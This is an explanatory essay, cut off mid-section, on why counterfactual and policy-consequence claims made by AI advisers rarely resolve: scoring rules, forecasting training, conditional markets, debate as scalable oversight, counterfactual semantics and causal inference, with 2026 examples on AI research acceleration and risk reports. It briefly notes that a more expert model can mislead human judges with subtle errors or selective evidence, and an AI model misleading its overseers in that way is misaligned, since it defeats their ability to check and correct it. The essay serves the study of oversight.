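# Counterfactual and policy-consequence claims that never resolve in AI oversight

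## Forecasts, debate and the missing outcome

People who oversee AI systems sometimes ask those systems what would follow from a decision. Suppose an AI developer can either release a new model now or spend three more months testing it first. Its managers ask an AI adviser whether a serious incident within the next year is more likely if they release now or if they delay. The adviser's answer is a policy-consequence claim, meaning a claim, made before the choice, about what would result from a given course of action. A year after the developer chooses, the managers know what followed, but they cannot observe what would have happened if they had chosen the other option. From then on, anything the adviser says about that other option is a counterfactual, meaning a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

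Supervisors want a way to tell whether to believe an AI's answer about a counterfactual or a policy's consequences, and a signal for training the AI to answer better. For ordinary forecasts, later events provide both.

### How people check a forecast

Suppose the question is whether the developer will publish a safety report on its new model by the end of the month. When the month ends, someone checks whether the report was published. Forecasters call this later observation resolution. It shows whether a forecast was right and lets it be scored. A well-made question specifies in advance the possible outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, and how to tell which one did.

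A forecast of 80% needs more than a tick or a cross, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Forecasters therefore use a proper scoring rule, a formula for rewarding probability forecasts under which reporting one's true belief maximises the expected reward. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, gives the quadratic rule as

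Q = 2r_i − (r_1² + r_2² + … + r_n²),

where r_1 to r_n are the probabilities that the forecaster reported for the n possible outcomes, and r_i is the one reported for the outcome that occurred. Scores run from −1 to 1. A forecaster who reports 80% for publication and 20% for no publication has a sum of squares of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the report appears, the score is 1.6 − 0.68 = 0.92. If it does not, the score is 0.4 − 0.68 = −0.28.

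Exaggerating lowers the forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports it has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × (−0.28) = 0.68. Reporting 95% instead would score 0.995 if the safety report appears and −0.805 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.635. The expected score always falls short of the honest one by the sum of the squared differences between the reported and believed probabilities, so only the honest report maximises it. Bickel calls a rule with a unique honest optimum "strictly proper". The Brier score, which forecasters use widely, is 1 − Q, so lower is better. The logarithmic rule, also strictly proper, gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability reported for what actually happened. These results assume a forecaster who cares only about the expected score. Under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse forecaster will report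 a probability closer to even odds than the one they believe.

A score of this kind can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs more like those that earned high rewards. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) took a collection of news articles frozen at a given date, generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen afterwards, and trained a language model on 5,120 of them with the logarithmic score as reward. A second language model with access to the later news determined the outcomes, and the team discarded any question it could not settle with high confidence. They tested the trained model on 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Training reduced the average squared gap between the model's probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained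 model was barely better than answering 50% to every question, which would give 0.25.

Later work gets more training out of each event. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search the news and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, then scored each forecast against the outcome. They obtained 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events on the betting site Polymarket, and the agent's Brier score on held-out events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, in which the agent answers questions that are still open and, once they resolve, receives a reward equal to the negative of its squared error. Eight consecutive days of this training improved the agent's predictions.

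### Markets, and bets that can be cancelled

A prediction market produces forecasts by letting people trade. In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson starts from the fact that one dollar is worth exactly as much as a pair of tickets, one paying $1 if there is a war and the other paying $1 if there is none. Once people trade the tickets separately, the price of the war ticket works as a probability of war. Traders who think the price is too low buy, and they profit on average if they are right, but here too they are paid only once the question resolves.

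Hanson then adds a decision, whether to move troops, and asks for the chance of war in each case. One way to run such a conditional market is to refund every bet if its condition fails. A trader who pays 20 cents for a war contract conditional on the troops moving gets the 20 cents back if the troops stay. If the troops move and peace holds, the trader loses the 20 cents; if they move and war follows, the contract pays $1 and the gain is 80 cents. Write X for the condition, Y for the outcome and c for the price. The expected profit is then

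P(X) × (P(Y|X) − c),

where P(Y|X) is the conditional probability, how likely Y is among the cases in which one observes X. The profit is zero when c equals P(Y|X), however likely or unlikely X itself may be. The refund is what makes the price a conditional forecast, a probability for an outcome given that some event happens, which counts only if the event does happen.

In his slides, Hanson compares the two prices, the chance of war if the troops move and the chance if they stay, and offers the comparison as advice on the decision. A decision market is a set of conditional markets used this way, with one for each option, and futarchy is Hanson's proposal to let such markets choose policies. The developer could open a similar pair of markets on whether a serious incident will occur, one conditional on release and the other on delay. It is contested whether the difference between the two prices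 would measure the effect of releasing.

Forecasting platforms that involve no money treat unmet conditions the same way. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* uses the example of Microsoft's search engine Bing reaching a 5% market share. Forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall if Bing reached that share, and a 44% chance if it did not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the forecasts made for that case, so the 56% is never scored.

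### Debate

People can supervise an AI that knows more than they do by scoring its answers against outcomes or by judging the answers themselves, as in much current training. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, point out that judging answers relies on people noticing a model's mistakes, and that a more expert model can mislead them with subtle errors or selective evidence. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable on tasks that the supervisors could not do or check unaided.

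Debate is one of these methods, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which agent said the most useful true things. The reward is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without staging the debate.

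The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A debater with a false answer has to defend every statement that supports it, while the opponent needs to expose only one of them. If this holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a judge who could never have found the answer can still recognise the winner. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go, who cannot evaluate the moves but can count the final score, which is evidence of who played better. They support the comparison with a formal argument about idealised judges, and they treat the asymmetry between lying and refuting as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

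The first worked example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about the consequences of a choice: "Where should I go on vacation?" Two agents, Alice and Bob, debate the answer before a judge. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent sees nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch her answer to Hawaii during the debate, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

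Facts about passports decide this exchange, and the judge could look them up. The judge could not look up which holiday would be better, because the traveller will visit only one of the destinations. Irving and colleagues assume that the human can rank pairs of destinations. They do allow a debater to argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence, and they want judges to reward an admission of ignorance when the debater can justify it.

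Tests since then have given mixed results. Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19. The judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate between two AIs, against 60.0% after hearing a single AI adviser argue for a randomly chosen side. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, also reviews less encouraging work, including a finding that debate was not significantly better than asking a weak AI judge directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Such experiments can measure accuracy only when the correct answers are known. Experts had checked each COVID-19 claim against scientific articles, but there is no known correct answer to the question about releasing or delaying.

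### Four situations

Some of the questions that the developer might ask will get their outcome and some will not.

A forecast that resolves soon is the easy case. After the release, the managers might ask whether users will report a serious incident in the first two weeks. Turtel and colleagues trained models on questions with similar horizons, from days to several weeks.

A forecast can also resolve too late to be useful. If the developer releases now, managers will find out whether a serious incident follows within a year, but long after they needed to know. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) makes the same point about economic and political outcomes in the distant future, which people have to plan for today. In training, developers can partly get around the delay by using past events and hiding the news that came afterwards.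 The model's earlier training data must not include the outcomes of those events, so a question with a one-year horizon requires a model whose earlier training data ends more than a year ago.

A forecast can also be voided because its condition never occurs. Suppose the adviser gives one probability of an incident if the developer releases now and another if it delays, and the developer releases. The forecast for delay is then void. Traders who bet on it get their money back, and a platform like Metaculus leaves it unscored, whether the adviser said 2% or 60%. If the developer had delayed, that forecast would have resolved and the one for release would have been void.

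When a claim compares two options and only one can be taken, no decision by the managers could have revealed both outcomes. "An incident is more likely if you release now than if you delay" compares two possible courses of events, and the developer can observe only one. If it releases now and an incident follows, the same incident might have followed a delay, or three months of testing might have caught the fault. If it releases after a delay, it can't observe what an immediate release would have done. Srinivasan and colleagues include the causal effects of policies among the questions whose true answer may be hard or impossible to obtain.

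Training on outcomes fails in both of these last cases, as the procedure of Turtel and colleagues shows. Their model produces four forecasts for each question. Each forecast is scored against the outcome, and training favours those that score above the average of the four. When a forecast is void, there is no outcome to score it against. The trainers can drop the question, in which case the adviser learns only from options that people actually took. Or they can give all four forecasts the same fixed score, in which case none beats the average and the model learns nothing. An adviser whose forecasts for chosen options are excellent can therefore still be badly wrong about the rejected ones, and an error about a rejected option affects its ranking against the chosen one just as much as an error about the chosen one would.

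A good forecasting record on questions that resolve is weak evidence that an adviser is skilled at questions that never do, though its skill may well carry over. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI forecasters, covers only systems whose predictions people can verify against outcomes, and leaves out work that estimates the effects of past events. That boundary is sensible for a survey about measured accuracy, but it excludes claims that compare the option someone took with one they didn't.

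Debate training can continue without an outcome because the judge's verdict supplies the reward. Two AIs could train on the release question indefinitely without anyone learning what a delay would have led to. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debaters arguing over the release can show the judge test results, records of earlier launches and flaws in each other's reasoning, but they can't show what would have happened over the following year if the developer had chosen the other option.

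## What would make a "what if" claim true

Suppose the adviser tells the managers that releasing now makes a serious incident more likely. The managers could take this as a claim about launches in general or about this one. A year later, they might make a similar claim about what would have changed if they had chosen differently. Evidence that settles one of these claims can leave the others unresolved.

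A claim about the average effect of a policy compares two rates across a population of cases. For launches of models like this one, it is the rate of incidents if every developer released at once, minus the rate if every developer waited three months. Write X = 1 for immediate release and X = 0 for delay, and Y = 1 for an incident and Y = 0 for none. The average effect is then

P(Y=1|do(X=1)) − P(Y=1|do(X=0)).

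The interventional probability P(Y|do(X)) is how likely Y is if someone makes X happen, regardless of what would normally cause it. It can differ from P(Y|X), the probability of Y given that X is observed, because developers who choose to release early may also differ from other developers in ways that affect incidents.

A claim such as "If we release now, the chance of a serious incident is 10%" is about one model, with its particular faults, safeguards and users. That chance can differ from the rate across all launches. If half of all launches carry a 2% chance of a serious incident and the other half carry an 18% chance, the overall rate is 10%, but 10% is the wrong figure for every launch.

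A counterfactual is about a particular past case, and judging it means taking account of how that case turned out. Suppose an incident followed the developer's release, and a manager says waiting would have prevented it. The incident is now evidence. It may have exposed a fault nobody knew about, and whether the manager is right depends on whether three months of testing would have caught that fault.

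Repeated randomised trials can settle the average effect. If several hundred developers flipped a coin to decide whether each launch went ahead or waited, the two groups would be alike on average, because the flip doesn't depend on anything about the models. The difference between their incident rates would then approach the average effect as the number of launches grew. This result would apply to launches like those in the trial, provided that one launch did not affect incidents at another.

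For a single case, a trial gives only an average over similar cases, which equals the chance of the outcome in that case if the chance is the same in all of them. Researchers can sort launches into narrower groups, by model size or type of safeguard, but eventually the launch in question will be the only one in its group. Running more trials does not in general settle a counterfactual, although trials sometimes limit what the answer can be.

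### The nearest possible world

No observable event makes a counterfactual true, so philosophers have looked elsewhere for its truth conditions. Most later work starts from Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) and David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). Both use possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone.

On Stalnaker's account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the nearest world where A happens, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from the actual world. For "if the developer had delayed, there would have been no incident", this is a world in which the developer delays but has the same model, staff, tests and users, and the claim is true if no incident follows there. A world in which every hacker also retires is further away, so what happens there is irrelevant. Adding a detail to the "if" part can change which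 world is nearest, and therefore whether the claim is true. The claim about delay can be true even if "if the developer had delayed and dismissed its testers, there would have been no incident" is false.

Lewis doubted that there is always a single nearest world. Several might tie, or there might be no nearest one. His example is a printed line less than an inch long, which we imagine being longer than an inch. For any length over an inch, there is another that is closer to an inch. Lewis therefore required only that some world where A and C both happen is nearer than every world where A happens without C.

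Kit Fine pointed out in a review of Lewis's book that nearness here cannot mean overall resemblance. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and the mechanism jams looks far more like ours than one with a nuclear war. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity that matter. Under this ranking, the nearest world matches ours until shortly before the button press, departs from it through a tiny violation of the laws of nature, and follows those laws afterwards. Approximate resemblance after the departure counts for little or nothing. The same rule must apply to claims about delaying the release. If an incident in fact happened, a world with a delay and an incident must not count as nearer just because it also has an incident.

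Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about a principle called conditional excluded middle, that one of these two statements is always true:

- If A had happened, C would have happened.
- If A had happened, C would not have happened.

If there is a single nearest world, the principle follows, since C either happens there or does not. Lewis rejected the principle because worlds can tie for nearest. In an example that goes back to W. V. Quine, suppose that the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. Worlds where both are French seem as near as worlds where both are Italian. On Lewis's account, "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" are then both false.

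Ordinary speech fits Stalnaker's view better. Someone who answers "no" when asked whether Bizet would have been Italian seems to mean that he would not have been, and Lewis admitted that denying both statements sounds like a contradiction. Stalnaker later said that our use of language doesn't settle which of the tied worlds to pick. Whichever we pick, exactly one of the two statements is true, so it is true that one or the other holds, but neither is determinately true. For the developer, the disagreement is over whether "would an incident have followed a delay?" must have a yes-or-no answer. If Lewis is right, an adviser may be made to choose between "there would have been an incident" and "there would not" when both are false.

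### Hájek's coin

Alan Hájek argues in the manuscript *Most Counterfactuals Are False* that this is the normal situation. Suppose nobody tossed a certain fair coin. It is not true that the coin would have landed heads if Ann had tossed it, because it might have landed tails. It is not true that it would have landed tails either, because it might have landed heads. Even if the coin were weighted toward heads, it would not be true that it would have landed heads, as long as tails remained possible.

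The argument about the coin applies to most other events. According to quantum mechanics, a cup that Ann lets go of has a minute chance of flying sideways. So it might not have fallen, and by the same reasoning it is false that it would have fallen. The same problem could arise even under deterministic laws, because "If Ann had let go of the cup" doesn't specify exactly how she lets go or what every air molecule is doing, and some of those exact arrangements might have a strange result. The outcome of a delayed release depends on which users try which requests and which attackers take notice, so the chance of a different outcome is much larger than it is for the cup.

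The argument assumes that the outcome might not have happened and that "might not" rules out "would". Stalnaker's side can deny the second assumption by reading "it might have landed tails" as "for all anyone knows, it would have landed tails", which is compatible with the coin's being one that would have landed heads. This blocks the conclusion that the "would" claim is false, but it doesn't make the ordinary claim about the cup true. If the odd worlds tie with the normal ones, that claim is as indeterminate as the one about the coin.

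Lewis proposed that remarkable coincidences in a possible world count against its nearness to ours. A dropped cup would fly sideways only if a vast number of particles moved together, so worlds where this happens are further off, and it is still true that the cup would have fallen. The proposal doesn't make worlds more distant because a coin lands tails or a security incident occurs three months after a delayed launch, since neither event is remarkable.

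Other philosophers argue that the truth of a counterfactual depends on the conversation. Karen Lewis, in *Elusive Counterfactuals* (2016), argues that speakers may set aside far-fetched possibilities that are irrelevant to their purposes, and that "the cup would have fallen" is true when they do. Hájek's argument depends on bringing those possibilities back in. Lewis's view is plausible for cups, but someone asking whether a delay would have prevented an incident cannot set aside the ways the delay might have failed to prevent it.

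On the remaining reply, counterfactuals are statements about chance. Hannes Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals*, takes "if A had happened, C would have happened" to be true if the chance of C given A was very high. "The cup would have fallen" is then true, while "the coin would have landed heads" and "the coin would have landed tails" are both false. Any cut-off short of certainty has an awkward consequence. Suppose the cut-off is 99%, and Ann considers buying every ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery with one sure winner. If she had bought them all, it is true of each ticket that it would have lost, but false that they all would have lost.

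A speaker can avoid the cut-off by stating the chance openly, as in "if Ann had tossed the coin, the chance of heads would have been one half." Hájek accepts claims like this, and holds that everyday counterfactuals are useful because they are close to true claims about high chances. An adviser could likewise report that if the developer had delayed, the chance of an incident would have been 3%. This seems the safest way to answer a question about an option nobody took. It also gives people less than they often want after an incident, which is to know whether the delay would have prevented it.

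The chances at the moment of choice also don't always settle whether a counterfactual is true. Suppose Ann bets on tails and the coin then lands heads. "If she had bet on heads, she would have won" sounds true, even though her chance of winning was one half when she placed the bet. Philosophers credit the example to Sidney Morgenbesser. We hold the result of the toss fixed because the bet didn't affect it. We couldn't do that if her bet had changed how the coin was tossed. So anyone assessing a counterfactual has to know what depends on what, and the models statisticians and computer scientists use make this explicit.

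### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Jerzy Neyman introduced potential-outcomes notation for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to other kinds of data from the 1970s. In this notation, each launch i has two potential outcomes, Y_i(1) if the developer releases at once and Y_i(0) if it delays. For that launch, the effect of releasing at once rather than delaying is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same launch, which Paul Holland named the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

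Holland described two ways round it. One, which he called the scientific solution, is to assume that things stay the same. To learn what a light switch does, a person flips it off, then on, and assumes that the lamp has not changed in between and that the earlier flip left no trace. This works well in a laboratory and badly for launches, because the world has changed three months later and a released model cannot be unreleased. The other, the statistical solution, gives up on the individual case and estimates an average. It works because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

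E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Researchers can estimate the two terms on the right from different launches, so they don't need to see both outcomes of any single launch. This works for averages, but not for other things the developer might want to know, such as the share of launches that a delay would rescue. That share depends on the combination of Y(0) and Y(1) for each launch, and researchers can't observe both for the same launch in any trial.

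Using this notation also means taking a side in the philosophers' dispute. It gives every launch a definite value of Y(0), even when the developer released, which amounts to accepting conditional excluded middle. Philip Dawid objected to this in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000) because no observation could test it. He argued that a person choosing between options needs only the probabilities of what would follow each.

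### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl's method computes the missing value, given enough assumptions. It starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable is produced from its causes and from background factors, together with probabilities for those factors. To answer a counterfactual about a particular case, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from what happened in that case.
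2. Change the action, by replacing the equation that normally determines it with the value in question.
3. Recompute the outcome, using the new action and the background factors from step 1.

The first step keeps whatever the action did not influence, as we intuitively do with Ann's coin. The second step departs from what actually happened only at the action, much as Lewis's tiny breach of law does.

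Two small models show how much the equations matter. In both, the background factor U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an experimenter sets the action X to 0 or 1 by tossing a separate fair coin. In model A, the outcome is Y = U, so the action makes no difference. In model B, the outcome is Y = X xor U, which is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Background factor | Model A: Y if X = 0 | Model A: Y if X = 1 | Model B: Y if X = 0 | Model B: Y if X = 1 |
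|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For launches, model A could describe a world where an incident happens if a hostile group takes an interest in the developer, regardless of when the launch takes place. In model B, half of the AI models (U = 0) have a fault that would cause an incident if they were released immediately, but three months of testing would remove it. The other half (U = 1) are sound today, but engineers would introduce a fault through a late change during those three months.

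In the trial, when X = 0, Y equals U in both models, so an incident occurs half the time. When X = 1, an incident occurs in model A if U = 1 and in model B if U = 0, which is also half the time. Each of the four combinations of X and Y therefore has probability 1/4 in both models, and a million trials would produce the same frequencies apart from sampling noise. In both models, the average effect of X is zero, and before U is known, the chance of an incident is the same for either value of X.

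Suppose the experimenter looks at one launch in which the developer released (X = 1) and an incident followed (Y = 1). Would there have been an incident if the developer had delayed?

Under model A, Y = U, so the incident means that U = 1. If X is set to 0, Y still equals U, so Y = 1 and the incident would have happened anyway.

Under model B, Y = X xor U. Since X = 1 and Y = 1, U must be 0. Changing X to 0 while keeping U at 0 gives Y = 0 xor 0 = 0, so under this model the delay would have prevented the incident.

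The models predict the same results for any trial of releases and delays, but they imply opposite answers about this launch. A forecaster trained on outcomes would learn to say 50% in either case and would earn the same score whichever model is true. Debaters who can cite only trial results can't show which model is true either.

Other evidence could distinguish the models. If investigators could measure U before the launch, they could check whether incidents follow immediate release when U = 1, as in model A, or when U = 0, as in model B. In practice, this means tracing the incident to its cause, then checking whether the planned tests would have detected that cause. This inquiry supports an answer by providing evidence for a model's equations, and it is only as reliable as the investigators' understanding of the mechanism.

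### Bounds

When data cannot pick out one answer, they may still exclude some. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out the limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). Let p₁ be the rate of incidents under immediate release in a randomised trial and p₀ the rate under delay. Among launches that went ahead at once and had an incident, the share that would have escaped it by waiting is at least

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁, or zero if this is negative,

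and at most

(1 − p₀)/p₁, or one if this is greater.

Suppose the rates are 10% and 4%, so that out of 1,000 launches, 100 would have an incident if released at once and 40 would if delayed. At most 40 of the 100 would still have an incident after a delay, so a delay would prevent at least 60 of those incidents. It could prevent all 100, if the 40 are entirely different launches. The probability that a delay would have prevented a randomly chosen incident is therefore between 60% and 100%. If both rates are 50%, as in models A and B, the range is 0% to 100%, so the trial doesn't narrow it at all.

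An assumption about the mechanism can determine the share exactly. If a delay never causes an incident that immediate release would have avoided, then all 40 launches are among the 100, and the share is 60%. This assumption also rules out model B. It may well be reasonable for extra testing, but it has to come from knowledge of how testing works, because we cannot check it with the trial.

Combining two sources of data can also sometimes settle a counterfactual that neither could settle alone. In a made-up example from Tian and Pearl, 1.6% of patients given a drug in a randomised trial die, against 1.4% of those not given it. From these rates alone, the drug could have caused as few as 12.5% of the deaths among patients who took it. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug and 0.2% of them die, while 2.8% of the other half die. The trial shows that if nobody took the drug,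 1.4% of all patients would die. The half who refuse it account for all of those deaths, since 2.8% of half the patients is 1.4% of all patients. So, setting aside sampling error, none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug caused every death among them.

### How fast would AI research go without AI?

Several of the main oversight claims of 2026 are about how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. These are different kinds of claims, though people often discuss them together as estimates of one "speed-up".

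*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports a small trial of an average effect. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two models from the developer Anthropic, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. More participants would make this figure more precise. However, the trial covers only one task and compares a newer AI model with an older one, so it does not show how much faster Anthropic's research as a whole goes than it would with no AI.

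Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR spent eleven weeks between August and October working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

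That conclusion compares two periods that both happened, so the difficulties lie in measuring the change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that growth in scores on an internal capabilities index sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

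METR also guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is a counterfactual about the past, because it depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same months without AI's help. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress with AI would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast as without it (2/1.2). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrive at 1.7.

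No one can observe the figure of 1.2. METR has some evidence against one rival explanation, which is faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident this growth does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Full publication would not settle the matter either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

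The dispute that followed was partly over which equations to use. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this growth cuts AI's share to under 50%. Tadepalli uses a formula of Ryan Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

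labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose AI quadruples the effective amount of labour and the company responds by quadrupling its research compute. Progress then quadruples. If we remove AI's labour but keep the extra compute, the formula gives 4^0.45, or about 1.9 times the original pace. But if the company bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, Pearl's third step removes that purchase too, because it recomputes everything that depends on the change, and progress falls back to the original pace. The right calculation depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what AI has done for Anthropic's progress should let compute fall too. Someone considering a limit on research compute, which Tadepalli thinks the result favours, needs to know what the compute contributes while the AI stays in use.

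Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers an unobserved cause from an observed pace, as in Pearl's first step. Doubling overall progress through better software alone would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the required gain in labour is the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report for themselves. This agreement somewhat supports the model, but less than it appears to, because each employee's report is also a guess about how slowly the work would have gone without AI.

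Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that depends on this sort of attribution. By Cotra's account, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. The word "plausibly" makes the condition much easier to apply, because an overseer need only judge that the evidence fits a causal model in which AI caused the increase, without ruling out every other model. METR was similarly cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

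In an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Whether this is true depends, as with METR's 80%, on how the lab would have fared over the same period without AI's help. Faster releases alone do not establish it, since more computing power or more staff might also have produced them.

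Steady progress would be no easier to interpret. Suppose a developer found that its models had improved at the same rate for years, even as AI came to write most of its code. That finding would be a measurement, like METR's comparison of two periods. Concluding that AI had no effect would require assuming that progress would have kept the same pace without AI, which is Holland's assumption that things stay the same. If new ideas take more and more work to find, as Cotra believes, progress might have slowed without AI, so AI could have contributed a lot even though the rate stayed the same.

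METR's October judgment about Anthropic's models combines a probability for a single case with a counterfactual. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from any misalignment (goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied only on Anthropic's own internal report.

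"The risk was low" is a claim about the chance of a catastrophe from a particular set of models in the summer of 2026. Nobody can rerun that summer to count how often a catastrophe happens. The absence of one since then is very weak evidence that the risk was low, because a one-in-five risk would most likely have passed without a catastrophe too.

"Mainly because capabilities were limited" implies that the chance of catastrophe would have been higher with more capable models and the same safeguards, but still low with the same models and weaker safeguards. Both claims have chances in their "then" part, so Hájek's argument does not refute them, and experiments can partly test them. Evaluators can remove a safeguard in a controlled setting, measure what a model manages to do, and track how the results change across model generations. Unlike the verdict alone, the explanation also matters for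 the next decision. A developer that was safe because of its safeguards could expect some protection to carry over to a stronger model, whereas one that was safe because its models were weak could not.

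## Why the probability given an action is not the effect of the action

To compare releasing now with delaying, the adviser could check how often incidents followed each choice in earlier launches. Those rates estimate the conditional probability P(Y|X), but the managers need the interventional probability P(Y|do(X)). The choice with the lower conditional probability of an incident can have the higher interventional probability.

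### A private warning

Suppose that before one launch in five, an internal test gives the managers a private warning of a serious fault. They delay 90% of the launches with a warning and 10% of those without. After a warning, the risk of an incident is 50% if they release at once and 30% if they delay. Without one, it is 5% and 3%. Delay therefore removes two fifths of the risk in both cases. Over 10,000 launches, the expected numbers are:

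| | Delayed | Incidents after delay | Released at once | Incidents after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1,800 | 540 | 200 | 100 |
| No warning | 800 | 24 | 7,200 | 360 |
| All launches | 2,600 | 564 | 7,400 | 460 |

Incidents follow 564 of the 2,600 delays (21.7%) and 460 of the 7,400 immediate releases (6.2%). Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that delaying more than triples the risk.

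The effect of delaying is the difference between the incident rate if managers delayed all 10,000 launches and the rate if they delayed none. If they delayed all of them, there would be 600 incidents among the 2,000 launches with a warning and 240 among the other 8,000, or 8.4% overall. If they delayed none, there would be 1,000 and 400, or 14% overall. Delaying therefore lowers the risk by 5.6 percentage points.

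Both calculations use the same four risks but weight them differently. With W for whether there is a warning,

P(Y|X) = Σ_w P(Y|X, W=w) × P(W=w|X)

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_w P(Y|X, W=w) × P(W=w).

The first formula uses the share of launches with that choice that had a warning, which is 69% for delays and under 3% for immediate releases. The second uses 20% for both.

With the managers' current habits, 1,024 of the 10,000 launches end in an incident. If they treated the bottom row as advice and released everything immediately, 1,400 would. The 6.2% figure would also no longer be accurate, because immediate releases would include all the launches with warnings.

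### When the two probabilities agree

The fault behind the warning is a confounder: it influences both the action and the outcome, so they correlate even if neither causes the other. The fault leads to a warning, which usually leads to a delay, and it also leads to incidents. This makes delays look as if they cause incidents, when delaying actually makes incidents less likely.

An outcome can also cause the action. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) uses the example of sickness and visits to the doctor. Records can show that the two go together, but not which causes the other, or how sick people would be if they were all sent to a doctor. Likewise, if a developer postponed launches after incidents in a limited preview, delays and incidents would go together in its records.

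Pearl's back-door condition specifies when data about what people chose are enough to work out an effect. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and looks for back-door paths, which are routes between the action and the outcome that start with an arrow pointing into the action. In the example, there is one:

delay ← warning ← fault → incident.

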